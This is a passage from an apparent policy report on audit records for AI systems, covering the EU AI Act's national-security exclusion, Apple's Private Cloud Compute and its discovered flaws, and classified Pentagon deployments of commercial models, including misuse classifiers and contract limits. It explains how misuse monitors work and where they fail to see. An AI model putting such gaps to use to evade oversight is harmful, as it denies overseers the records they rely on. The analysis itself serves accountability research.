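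Court records provide an outside check on the police log. Suppose police ran 40 live searches in six months, requested authorization for 38 of them, and received three refusals. If they erased the log entries for the three refused searches and the two they never told the judge about, the log would contain 35 searches, the same number the judge approved, and an inspector would see nothing wrong. If the entries had consecutive numbers that nobody could alter unnoticed, the inspector would find five gaps and only three refusals to explain them. The marker left for a refused search could contain just its number, its times and the judge's decision, so police wouldn't keep even a hash of the traveler's face.

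Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou doubt that data protection authorities have the resources for this work. The authorities already struggle to enforce data protection law and have done little under the Law Enforcement Directive. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou also question whether the authorities, as supervisors under the AI Act, will have the independence that EU law requires for data protection.

Under the 2026 amendments, an equality body that wants to know whether a system misidentifies Black people more often than other people must ask the supervisor for the documentation created under the Act. The supervisor must obtain it from the provider or the police if necessary. The European Parliament and Council preserved any power the equality body already has to ask the police directly.

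### The national security exclusion

None of these duties applies to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Article 2(3) excludes these systems regardless of the type of organization, so the exclusion can cover a police unit or a private contractor as well as an army or an intelligence agency.

The main argument for the exclusion is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state alone. Recital 24 relies on this, and also cites the operational needs and national rules specific to national security work. For military AI, it describes international law as a more suitable framework. A second, practical argument is that a log of everyone an intelligence agency has searched for would be very valuable to a foreign spy, and each supervisor allowed to read it would add to the risk of a leak.

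One objection to the exclusion is that it removes the logging duty where secrecy is greatest and outsiders have the fewest other sources. The traveler at the station at least knows that the police stopped someone by mistake, while a person whom an intelligence agency follows through the same station may never find out. The risk of leaks doesn't fully answer this objection, because an agency can keep a log without publishing it, and Article 78(3) already provides for supervisors with security clearance. The treaty argument is stronger, but it is about who should write the rules and doesn't show that the agencies need no log.

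Despite the exclusion, national law may still require intelligence agencies to keep records, as US rules do for classified systems. The United States also has separate rules for military AI. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies, and in a 2021 judgment on British mass interception, the European Court of Human Rights called for intelligence services to keep detailed records at each stage so that others could supervise them.

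The word "exclusively" is hard to enforce. If an intelligence agency runs a live search for a suspected spy and also looks for robbery suspects for the police, the second use is law enforcement and the Act covers it. A log of the databases searched could reveal the second use, because a search for spies has no obvious need for a list of robbery suspects. But if the agency classes the whole operation as national security, it will not treat the Act's logging duty as binding. A supervisor who doubts that classification would have to rely on the agency's account and whatever records national law requires it to keep.

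## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, an AI service that keeps no user data

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for iPhones, iPads and Macs, so that its servers keep no record of what anyone asked. It is a consumer service, not a classified system, and Apple itself chose to forbid keeping data. The service is useful to this report because Apple has published so much of its design.

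Apple built Private Cloud Compute because phones can't run the largest models. A server has to decrypt a prompt before a model can process it, so Apple can't rely on encryption alone to keep itself from reading prompts, the way it does with messages between two iPhones. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (June 2024) describes a server that can read a request but should be unable to keep it or show it to Apple's staff.

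### From the phone to the server and back

For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to see what happens when a user asks for a summary of a long email. On the version of macOS they tested, proofreading stayed on the Mac while summaries went to Apple's servers. The software made this choice without telling the user.

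1. **Permission.** The device identifies itself to Apple and receives a long-lived token, which it exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs the tokens "blind", without seeing their final values. It can later recognize a token as valid but can't tell whose device received it.
2. **Choice of servers.** Apple's load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, offers the device a few that are probably free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a chosen person to a server that someone has compromised.
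3. **Attestation.** Each server supplies an attestation, a signed statement from its hardware about which software it is running. The device looks for that software in a public log and refuses to use the server if the software isn't there.
4. **Encryption.** The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed the check can open it. A security chip in each server holds the decryption key and doesn't let anyone copy it.
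5. **Delivery.** The request travels through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the device's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple's servers can read the request but don't see the address.
6. **Processing.** A gateway checks the one-time token. The server decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the summary.
7. **Deletion.** The server deletes the email and the summary. From time to time it also recycles the memory it used, in case anything remains there.

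A further safeguard covers data that reach the server's disk by accident. Every time the server restarts, the security chip generates a new random key for the disk and discards the old one, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. Between restarts, deletion depends on the software alone. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a request it has decrypted. The user therefore needs evidence about the server's software.

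### Logs with fixed fields

When an ordinary cloud service breaks down, engineers often open a remote shell, a command line for controlling a distant server. Apple worried that an engineer hurriedly backing up a server might also copy users' data, or that a criminal might steal the engineer's password. Because rules about access are hard to enforce once someone has logged in, Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging tools out of Private Cloud Compute's servers.

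Apple left out general-purpose logging for a similar reason. In most software, a programmer can write any text to the log, so a line added to investigate a fault might record "could not summarize" followed by the whole email. Apple's servers can send out only log entries and measurements whose structure Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. A made-up example is an error code of 17 and a processing time of 2.4 seconds. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, announced the release of source code for several components, including the program that filters these logs.

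Apple says it may still collect the approximate size of a request and its answer, the feature used, and the time the request took, but that it can't link this information to the person's account. A metadata-only record would normally also identify the user. An engineer could use Apple's data to see that summaries had become slow on a particular day.

The user can keep a fuller record. An iPhone can produce a report of the requests it has sent to the service, covering the last 15 minutes or the last seven days, according to Apple's instructions in Daring Fireball's *How to Generate a Report of Apple Intelligence Requests* (2025). The user can export the report as a file or turn reporting off. In practice, the ban on keeping requests applies to Apple but not to the user who made them.

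### The public log of software versions

Apple publishes a tamper-evident log with a hash of every piece of code that runs on the servers. Because of the device's check in step 3, a server running software that isn't in the log receives no requests.

Warhead inspectors had trouble confirming that a sealed machine was running the program they had studied. In Private Cloud Compute, every request comes with an attestation that gives the user's device evidence of which program the server is running, as long as the hardware that signs the attestation is sound.

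Apple also publishes the software. Researchers can download each version, run it on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, change it, and watch how it handles a request. They can check the log for consistency. Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

Apple promises to publish each new version of the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. A version that secretly stored prompts could therefore run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it. Its hash would stay in the log, though, so Apple would be taking a considerable risk.

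Researchers also can't rebuild the software from source and confirm that they get the same program. Apple has released the source code only for selected components, under a limited license, and Dittmar and colleagues found that the builds are not reproducible. Researchers therefore have to study the compiled program, which is slower and makes it easier to miss something.

An outside auditor also checks part of the process. Apple publishes a quarterly report on how it prepares, verifies and protects the servers. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI service that runs on them.

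### When an authorized user misuses the model

All of this evidence concerns what the servers could do. Each log entry identifies a version of the software and contains nothing about any request. If an agency ran its own model on servers of this design, and an inspector later heard that user A17 had asked it to profile a journalist, the inspector could not use the log to check whether that was true.

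| Inspector's question | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| Which software could have handled the request? | The log lists every approved version |
| Could that software have kept the prompt? | Researchers can examine and run it |
| Could an administrator have read the prompt? | The software offers no remote shell, though a flaw might give access |
| Did A17 use the model that morning? | Nothing on the servers identifies A17; A17's device might |
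| What did A17 ask, and what did the model answer? | Nothing on the servers; A17's device might help |
| Did A17 break the rules? | Nothing, unless evidence survives elsewhere |

A17 had permission to use the model, so the tokens were valid. The software was genuine and deleted the prompt as promised. Every check would succeed, and the inspector would still learn nothing about the journalist. The best remaining record would be on A17's own device, where A17 could have switched off logging.

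The tokens let Apple limit how much people use the service. Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests with one long-lived token before Apple blocked it until the next day. As few as 400 requests in a row could trigger a second limit that disabled the token for one or two months. These limits can stop someone who floods the service, but A17 needs only one prompt.

Apple does send the long-lived token to the server inside each encrypted request, so that it could act against abuse in future, but it hadn't built that function when Dittmar and colleagues ran their tests. Other providers keep the text for a while. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) contrasts Apple's service with Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock platform, where the provider must retain data for 30 days. An inspector who hears about A17 within that period might find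 the prompt there, but a thief might also be able to steal it.

### The move to Google's data centers

Until 2026, the service ran only on Apple's own chips and in its own buildings. On June 8, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would also run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors. Apple was adding protections gradually over a summer preview, so the new servers didn't have all of them at first.

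These servers use hardware enclaves, protected parts of a processor whose contents the machine's operator, here Google, isn't meant to read. A skilled attacker with physical access to a server may be able to defeat an enclave's protections and read data during processing. In its own data centers, Apple addressed this by photographing components in detail before sealing each server, and by making it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a particular machine. For Google's data centers, Apple keeps an append-only record of all the hardware in use. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation must also rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's failure shouldn't be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation.

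Only Apple approves the software. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says Google and Apple developed an open-source version of the software beneath the enclaves so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government demanded data from Google that Apple would have fought to protect. If the design works, Google has no readable requests to hand over, and it couldn't start collecting them by changing the software, because iPhones would reject any version Apple hadn't approved. A government could instead order Apple to approve a version that records prompts, but Apple would have to list it in the public log, where researchers could eventually find it. However, the servers are in Google's buildings, where Apple's protections against tampering are newer and less tested than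 those in Apple's own buildings.

### A service that does more than answer once

Apple originally designed Private Cloud Compute for single requests, such as a summary, but has since added functions that make "keeps no data" harder to define. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published terms, has a copy of the contents page of Apple's security guide. The page lists an agent that holds conversations and uses tools over a lasting connection, with "bounded cross-request state". Some data must therefore outlast a single answer, so anyone checking Apple's promise to delete data now has to determine when a conversation ends, as well as when the server has replied.

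Tools create another difficulty because they may keep data that the AI server has deleted. Apple's software can search the web for current information under separate privacy terms, and the search service may keep the query, much as a document store on a classified network may keep its own log. For some lookups, Apple uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that fetches a record without revealing to the database which one. This protects the query, but it also removes evidence that an investigator might have used. If A17 used this method, the database's log couldn't show whether it had looked up the journalist.

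Apple also lets outside developers use the service in their apps, with a daily limit for each user. The app handles the prompt sent to Apple's servers and the answer they return, so it could store both.

### Flaws that outsiders found

Dittmar and colleagues made more than 40,000 requests and found that the answers didn't depend on earlier ones. One would expect this from servers that keep nothing, but it can't rule out a server that stores requests and never uses them. The devices mostly followed Apple's published protocol, with exceptions that concerned the tokens.

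Each one-time token contains a number calculated from the long-lived token T and a salt s:

n = H(T ‖ s)

Anyone who has T, s and the one-time token can check whether they belong together. With several one-time tokens, that person could tell which requests came from the same device, though not whose device it was. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three values only to the server that processes the request.

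The servers were also less strict than Apple's documentation suggested. They accepted tokens taken from another Mac and accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. They didn't check the signature on the long-lived token, although the published source code contains that check. These faults didn't expose anyone's prompts, but because of them, an investigator couldn't reliably use a token to show which device sent a request, even if Apple had saved every token.

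The missing signature check also shows that reading source code isn't enough to establish what a live service does. Someone who read the code would have concluded that the servers performed the check, but Dittmar and colleagues sent altered tokens to the live service and found that they didn't. They reported all their findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

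A more serious flaw became public in July. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, 2026) reports that Drinor Selmanaj, a researcher at the security company Sentry, found a way to take over part of a server's startup and divert data about its AI requests to another machine. Apple paid him $150,000, according to *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026). Attestation can confirm that a server runs the published software, but that software may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Selmanaj found this flaw using Apple's public research environment, which is a good reason to provide such an environment.

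### Google's memory and Meta's outside log

Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, is moving away from keeping no user data. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced lasting memory on the servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, explains that this is meant to let an assistant remember a user across devices. A phone and a laptop could then use the same history.

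Apple's servers don't keep the text of single requests, so a court order can't recover it from them. With lasting memory of this kind, some of the text may exist for months, and an investigator's access to it would depend on who can unlock it. An assistant's memory would still be a poor audit log, because it only needs to hold what is useful to the assistant, such as a user's preference for morning flights, and can leave out most of what the user typed.

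Unlike Apple's service, Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, has an outside party host the log of its software, according to sysdesign-wiki, a technical reference site that quotes Meta's description. Meta also promised to give researchers the software image that runs on its servers.

A company that ran its own log could try to keep two versions of it and list spying software only in the copy that one person's phone receives. An independent host makes this harder, unless the host colludes with the company. sysdesign-wiki lists this collusion as a possible failure and suggests using several witnesses.

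### The same design on a classified network

An agency couldn't simply copy Apple's service onto a Secret network. The US rules for classified systems require audit records that establish who did what and when, while Apple's blind tokens and relay hide who is asking. The agency would have to remove the tokens and relay, identify the user some other way, or rely on the keystroke monitoring already on analysts' computers.

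Attestation would still be valuable, because it works equally well for software that logs every request. The agency could run a version that logs a cryptographic commitment to each prompt before answering and sends the encrypted text to a controlled enclave. An inspector with the attestations could then confirm that the servers had been running that version. This would make it harder for requests to bypass the log, though a flaw in the software could still let some go unlogged.

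Apple alone signs the software for Private Cloud Compute, and customers' phones enforce its decision. Somebody would also have to sign the software on a classified network. If the AI company signed alone, it would be approving filters and settings that its staff might not have clearance to see. The agency could approve a version without the log if it were the only signer. Requiring both signatures would prevent either from making changes alone, but urgent repairs would take longer, especially on a network with no outside connection.

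The agency must next decide who may inspect the software. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes review by the organization itself, an outside party, and the wider community. Apple allows all three to some extent. On a classified network, the community could examine the commercial parts, such as the operating system and the program that runs the model, if the company published them. Only cleared reviewers could examine the filters written for secret work. Because fewer people would look for flaws like the one Selmanaj found, the agency would be wise to keep the classified part small.

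A list of software versions also needs supporting documents. RFC Editor's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standards document from 2026, describes how to publish signed statements about software. These statements can include test results, release approvals and records of deployment. An inspector could use a deployment record to identify which version handled requests on the day A17 was at work.

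The witness is the hardest part of Apple's system to replace on a classified network. Millions of phones check Apple's log, and they belong to the people whose data are at risk, although Apple writes their software too. An agency with a classified network owns both the servers and the terminals, so it could set the terminals to accept software that isn't in the log. An inspector general or a court would therefore need its own copy of the log's root and a way to request attestations directly from the servers.

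The witness should also keep every root it receives. Digital witnesses countersign a log's latest root, but transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* warns that misuse of a witness's signing key is hard to detect, because witnesses don't store a history of what they signed. A court could solve this by filing a dated copy of each root. The copies would contain no prompts, and hashes of software are much less sensitive than hashes of what analysts type. The copies would let the court show which software the agency had approved on a given date, even if the agency's log later differed.

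## Commercial AI models on classified US networks

When an AI company's model runs on a classified network, the company cannot read users' prompts, because they stay inside the network's security boundary and the company is outside it. Apple had to design servers to get the same result with its own staff. The government can still keep a full record, but the AI company can't check whether the government follows the company's terms of use. This became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

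### How a company's model gets inside

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are stored in files, so a company can supply a copy and a cloud provider can load it onto servers inside the classified network. The Pentagon grades these servers by "impact level". Level 6 is for information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. Level 7 is stricter and covers Top Secret data, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

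In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Palantir, a defense software company, hosted Anthropic's model, Claude, inside the secure networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes Claude on these networks as more of a chatbot than an agent. It appeared on top of existing software in a few places, where it summarized information, and had no connection to weapons.

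When an analyst used Claude this way, the terminal, Palantir's software and the cloud servers could each record the prompt, but Anthropic's servers received nothing. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes a court statement by Ramasamy, written for the company, that Anthropic could not access military users' prompts or log in to change the model. Any update needed approval from the government and the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services.

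### Why the company's monitoring can't follow

Anthropic looks for misuse on its own service with classifiers, AI systems that sort text into categories. One classifier labels conversations as harmful or harmless. A further step reviews several flagged conversations together, which helps clear up false alarms, as Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains.

Sending a flagged prompt from a Secret network to Anthropic's ordinary servers would be spillage, and an employee who reviewed the prompt would need a security clearance and an official reason to see it.

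Ordinary military work also looks like misuse. A question about how to destroy a radar station might be a warning sign on a public chatbot, but it could be an analyst's assignment on a military network. A classifier designed for the public would constantly flag legitimate work, and a reviewer would have to know the analyst's orders to recognize real abuse.

A company could instead run its classifiers inside the boundary and employ cleared staff to review the results. It could also ask for only the total number of flags, if an official agreed to release it. But if the total for June were 12, the company couldn't tell whether 12 analysts had broken the rules or one had triggered every flag through legitimate research on Iranian reactors.

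### A classifier built across the boundary

Anthropic built one monitor for AI conversations with NNSA, which had earlier bought the diskless terminals for the weapons laboratories. NNSA knows which questions suggest that someone is trying to build a nuclear weapon, but much of that knowledge is classified and couldn't be shared with Anthropic. Anthropic had its users' conversations but wanted to protect their privacy.

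NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. They repeated these steps to improve the results.

| Holder | What it sent across | What it kept |
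|---|---|---|
| NNSA | The list of indicators, example prompts, and its judgment of the labels | Classified information about weapons |
| Anthropic | Artificial prompts and the classifier's scores | Users' conversations |

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also show what was in the test. Only missed prompts caused errors, so if a share p of the prompts was harmful, then

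5.2% × p = 3.8%, which gives p ≈ 73%

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. With 300, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80. The absence of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would raise them on a public service, where almost every conversation is harmless.

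The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a percentage of real Claude conversations. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but the step that reviews conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who had entered dangerous prompts without knowing it was running.

A company and the Pentagon could use the same method to test a filter on a classified network. Either side could write artificial prompts and share only the scores. That would measure how well the filter works but wouldn't reveal whether anyone had misused the model.

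### From one supplier to eight

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Claude remained the only one of these companies' models on the Pentagon's classified networks for months afterwards. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon on a court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, published terms the next day, and added stricter wording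 on March 2.

On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

One of the Pentagon's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, this was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that the exchange raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. A company that cannot see the prompts sent to its model has few ways other than asking to learn how the model is used.

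On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to bring AI to its Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". Its announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, does not mention safety filters, logs or monitoring by the companies. DefenseScoop couldn't establish which companies were already authorized to start.

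Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that he expected to finish by the end of the month. The 180-day period had ended on September 2. Investigators may still need the logs of what Claude wrote, because once the Pentagon removes the model, they can't rerun the old prompts on its network.

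The courts have disagreed about the label. On August 27, a federal court in California set aside a designation under one procurement law. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a broader 2018 law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

### What OpenAI's terms promise

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The part of the contract it quotes is weaker. That text forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and from taking over other high-stakes decisions only where those same rules require a person's approval.

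OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as the contract. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI won't install them on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. This promise is the easiest to check without reading prompts, because it concerns only where the weights are. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. But a model in a data center could also pick targets for a drone over a radio link, so keeping it in the cloud rules out only one way to build such a weapon.

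OpenAI also runs the "safety stack", the filters and other protections around the model. It keeps full discretion over them and won't supply a model without them. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI doesn't explain what the researchers do or whether they read prompts.

OpenAI concludes from these arrangements that it can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. How much it can verify depends on the limit. For example, the March 2 update excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they sign a new agreement. A metadata-only record could show whether an NSA account had used the model without anyone needing to read a prompt.

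The surveillance limit is much harder to check. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies. Suppose analyst A17 uploads phone locations from a data broker and asks which phones visit a certain port every week. Some of the phones belong to Americans. Tracking them may be accidental if A17 is looking for a foreign smuggler, but it is deliberate if A17 picked the port because an American journalist works there. The prompt could be identical in both cases, so a classifier that sees only the prompt can't tell them apart. A reviewer would need A17's earlier prompts, the uploaded data and some knowledge of the assignment, which would be available only if someone had kept them.

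### What the terms leave out

OpenAI published only what it considered the relevant language, so the full contract may say more about records. The public text leaves these questions open:

| Question | What OpenAI published | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system log? | It runs classifiers, with no word on whether they save prompts or verdicts | A blocked prompt may leave no trace |
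| Who holds the log? | Nothing | The holder can limit what everyone else sees |
| How long does the holder keep it? | Nothing | Tracking a person may become visible only over months |
| Who may read it? | Some OpenAI staff have clearances | A clearance alone gives no right to read a particular file |
| Can the holder change it unnoticed? | Nothing | Without an outside witness, an administrator could rewrite it |
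| What happens after a violation? | OpenAI could end the contract | It would first have to find out |

Some of this may be secret for good reason, since a list of the exact phrases that trigger a filter would help someone evade it. But knowing how long the Pentagon keeps prompts would be of little use to a spy, and outsiders need that information to judge the claim of verification.

"Independently" is also hard to interpret. If the Pentagon holds the only log, OpenAI depends on its customer for the evidence. If OpenAI holds it, the public has to trust a supplier that earns money from the contract. An inspector general with a copy of the log's root could check on both. Attested servers like Apple's could also show that a particular version of the filter was running.

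### Objections from both sides

Scientific American criticized the deal, saying OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand and then "hastily" added surveillance limits after a backlash from the public and its own staff. In its March 2 update, published before the article, OpenAI had said it added the wording to make its principles as clear as possible, though clearer wording doesn't settle who would notice a violation.

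Anthropic had objected that the contracts the Pentagon offered it wouldn't uphold Anthropic's limits. OpenAI answered that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that OpenAI's contract made this explicit. OpenAI also wrote that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published language only partly supports the claim about later changes. It cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, which ties the contract to that edition. But it also refers to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" without dates, and a government lawyer could read those as the rules in force on the day of use.

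The Pentagon objects that companies have too much control. Michael warned that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic replied in an April filing that it has no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon deploys it and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon can test each model before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but found that the risk lay in how Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon couldn't keep using an old version forever.

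Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought that the 2018 law covered only deceptive or subversive acts and that openly enforcing a contract's limits was neither. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic told a court that it could neither see nor change its model, while OpenAI told the public that it could verify how the Pentagon uses its models and update their filters. By these accounts, OpenAI has more control over its models than Anthropic. The majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which OpenAI accepted. But the majority's broad reading of the law seems to give a future Secretary a case against any company that updates its filters in a way the Pentagon dislikes.

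### The 2024 rules and what replaced them

In 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on AI in national security. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and set out steps to protect people's rights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, replaced NSM-25. ExecutiveGov reports that the new memorandum also rescinded "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, so the 2024 rules no longer appear to bind agencies.

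*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new memorandum calls for AI use consistent with civil liberties but gives agencies little information on how to achieve it. The memorandum is more specific about suppliers, barring them from disabling systems that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed. Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, reports that companies also need approval before they alter a model in military use.

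That approval rule may limit OpenAI's promise to update its classifiers. If a classifier counts as part of the model, OpenAI would need the Pentagon's consent to tighten a filter meant to catch the Pentagon's misuse. But the rule would help an auditor, because each request would create a dated record of what changed and who agreed to it.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI and its 2022 plan for applying them remain in place. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* rescinded a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum on the security of classified systems, but it kept a role for CNSS, the committee responsible for the logging baselines.

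### When a prompt becomes a federal record

Security rules require classified systems to log events. The Federal Records Act separately determines which of the resulting files an agency must preserve as evidence of government business. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives issued guidance on AI, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

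Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a prompt is likely to be a federal record if an agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes. A model's answer is likely to be one if the agency saves it and uses it for official business. Typing a question into a model doesn't by itself create a record.

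If A17 asks about ships in a port, reads the answer and drops the subject, the question and answer are probably non-records, and the Act doesn't prevent the agency from deleting them. If A17 saves the answer in an agency system and uses it in a report, the answer probably becomes a record. Even then, the agency might not have to keep it for long. The agency can destroy an "intermediary" record once it has created the final document. It can destroy a "transitory" record, which is one needed for less than 180 days, when the record is no longer useful.

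The rule for audit trails is circular for investigators. An agency may log everything its staff do with an AI system, but the log isn't a federal record until, for example, the security department captures part of it to investigate an employee. Before that, the agency might treat the log as a non-record and delete it, even the week before somebody reports A17. The retention rules for security logs may prevent this, but they don't necessarily cover the full text of prompts.

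An agency hasn't necessarily "received" material that stays on an outside company's platform, such as ChatGPT. If a contractor holds the only copy of a classifier's verdicts, the agency could argue that they aren't its records. The Archives' guidance leaves the decision about what counts as a record mainly to each agency.

The Army set a stricter rule in August 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (U.S. Army, 2025) requires system owners to retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records that can be traced and audited. It also requires them to identify which parts of an exchange qualify as records, so an owner could conclude that some parts need not be kept. The rule applies only to the Army, so a Navy analyst who asked the same model the same question might leave a much less complete record.

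### GAO's findings on Pentagon oversight

On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the military services and agencies carry it out.

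In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that office from the Deputy Secretary of Defense's supervision to that of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Michael, the Under Secretary, led the push for fewer limits in AI contracts and now also supervises the office that oversees responsible use. In January 2026 a new strategy defined Responsible AI to include using models without company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

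GAO recommended that the office define the roles and meeting schedule of its Responsible AI council and address its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten Responsible AI posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete in April.

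GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Seven expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. The Air Force said the data or algorithms behind suppliers' models weren't transparent enough.

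These answers come from a survey in the summer of 2025, before the eight agreements, and ten projects are too few to represent the 378 or more that the Pentagon has reported. Still, they weaken the assumption that the government is monitoring what the companies can't see. If nobody monitors a model's outputs, any log will go unread until someone complains.

### Training models on classified data

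In the arrangements described so far, a model processes classified documents but isn't trained on them. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. This could embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models. Officials expected the training to make the models more accurate.

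The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it, according to a summary by The Decoder. The Pentagon planned to test the approach on unclassified data first. By September, models tuned for government use were running on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, but that platform is for unclassified work, so their presence there isn't evidence that training on classified data has begun.

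Training would turn the weights into a lasting store of classified information. During training, software shows the model a document, measures how badly it predicts the text, and adjusts the weights slightly so that it would do better. Writing w for the weights, d for a document, g for the direction of the adjustment and a for its size:

w₁ = w₀ + a × g(w₀, d₁)
w₂ = w₁ + a × g(w₁, d₂)

Suppose the agency must purge d₁. It can't just subtract the first adjustment, because it calculated the second from weights that d₁ had already changed, and d₁ affects the millions of later adjustments in the same way. To remove that influence with certainty, the agency has to retrain from w₀ without d₁. If it saved the weights every week and the item to be purged was first used in week 3 of 10, it could restart from the copy saved at the end of week 2, but it would still have to redo eight weeks of training.

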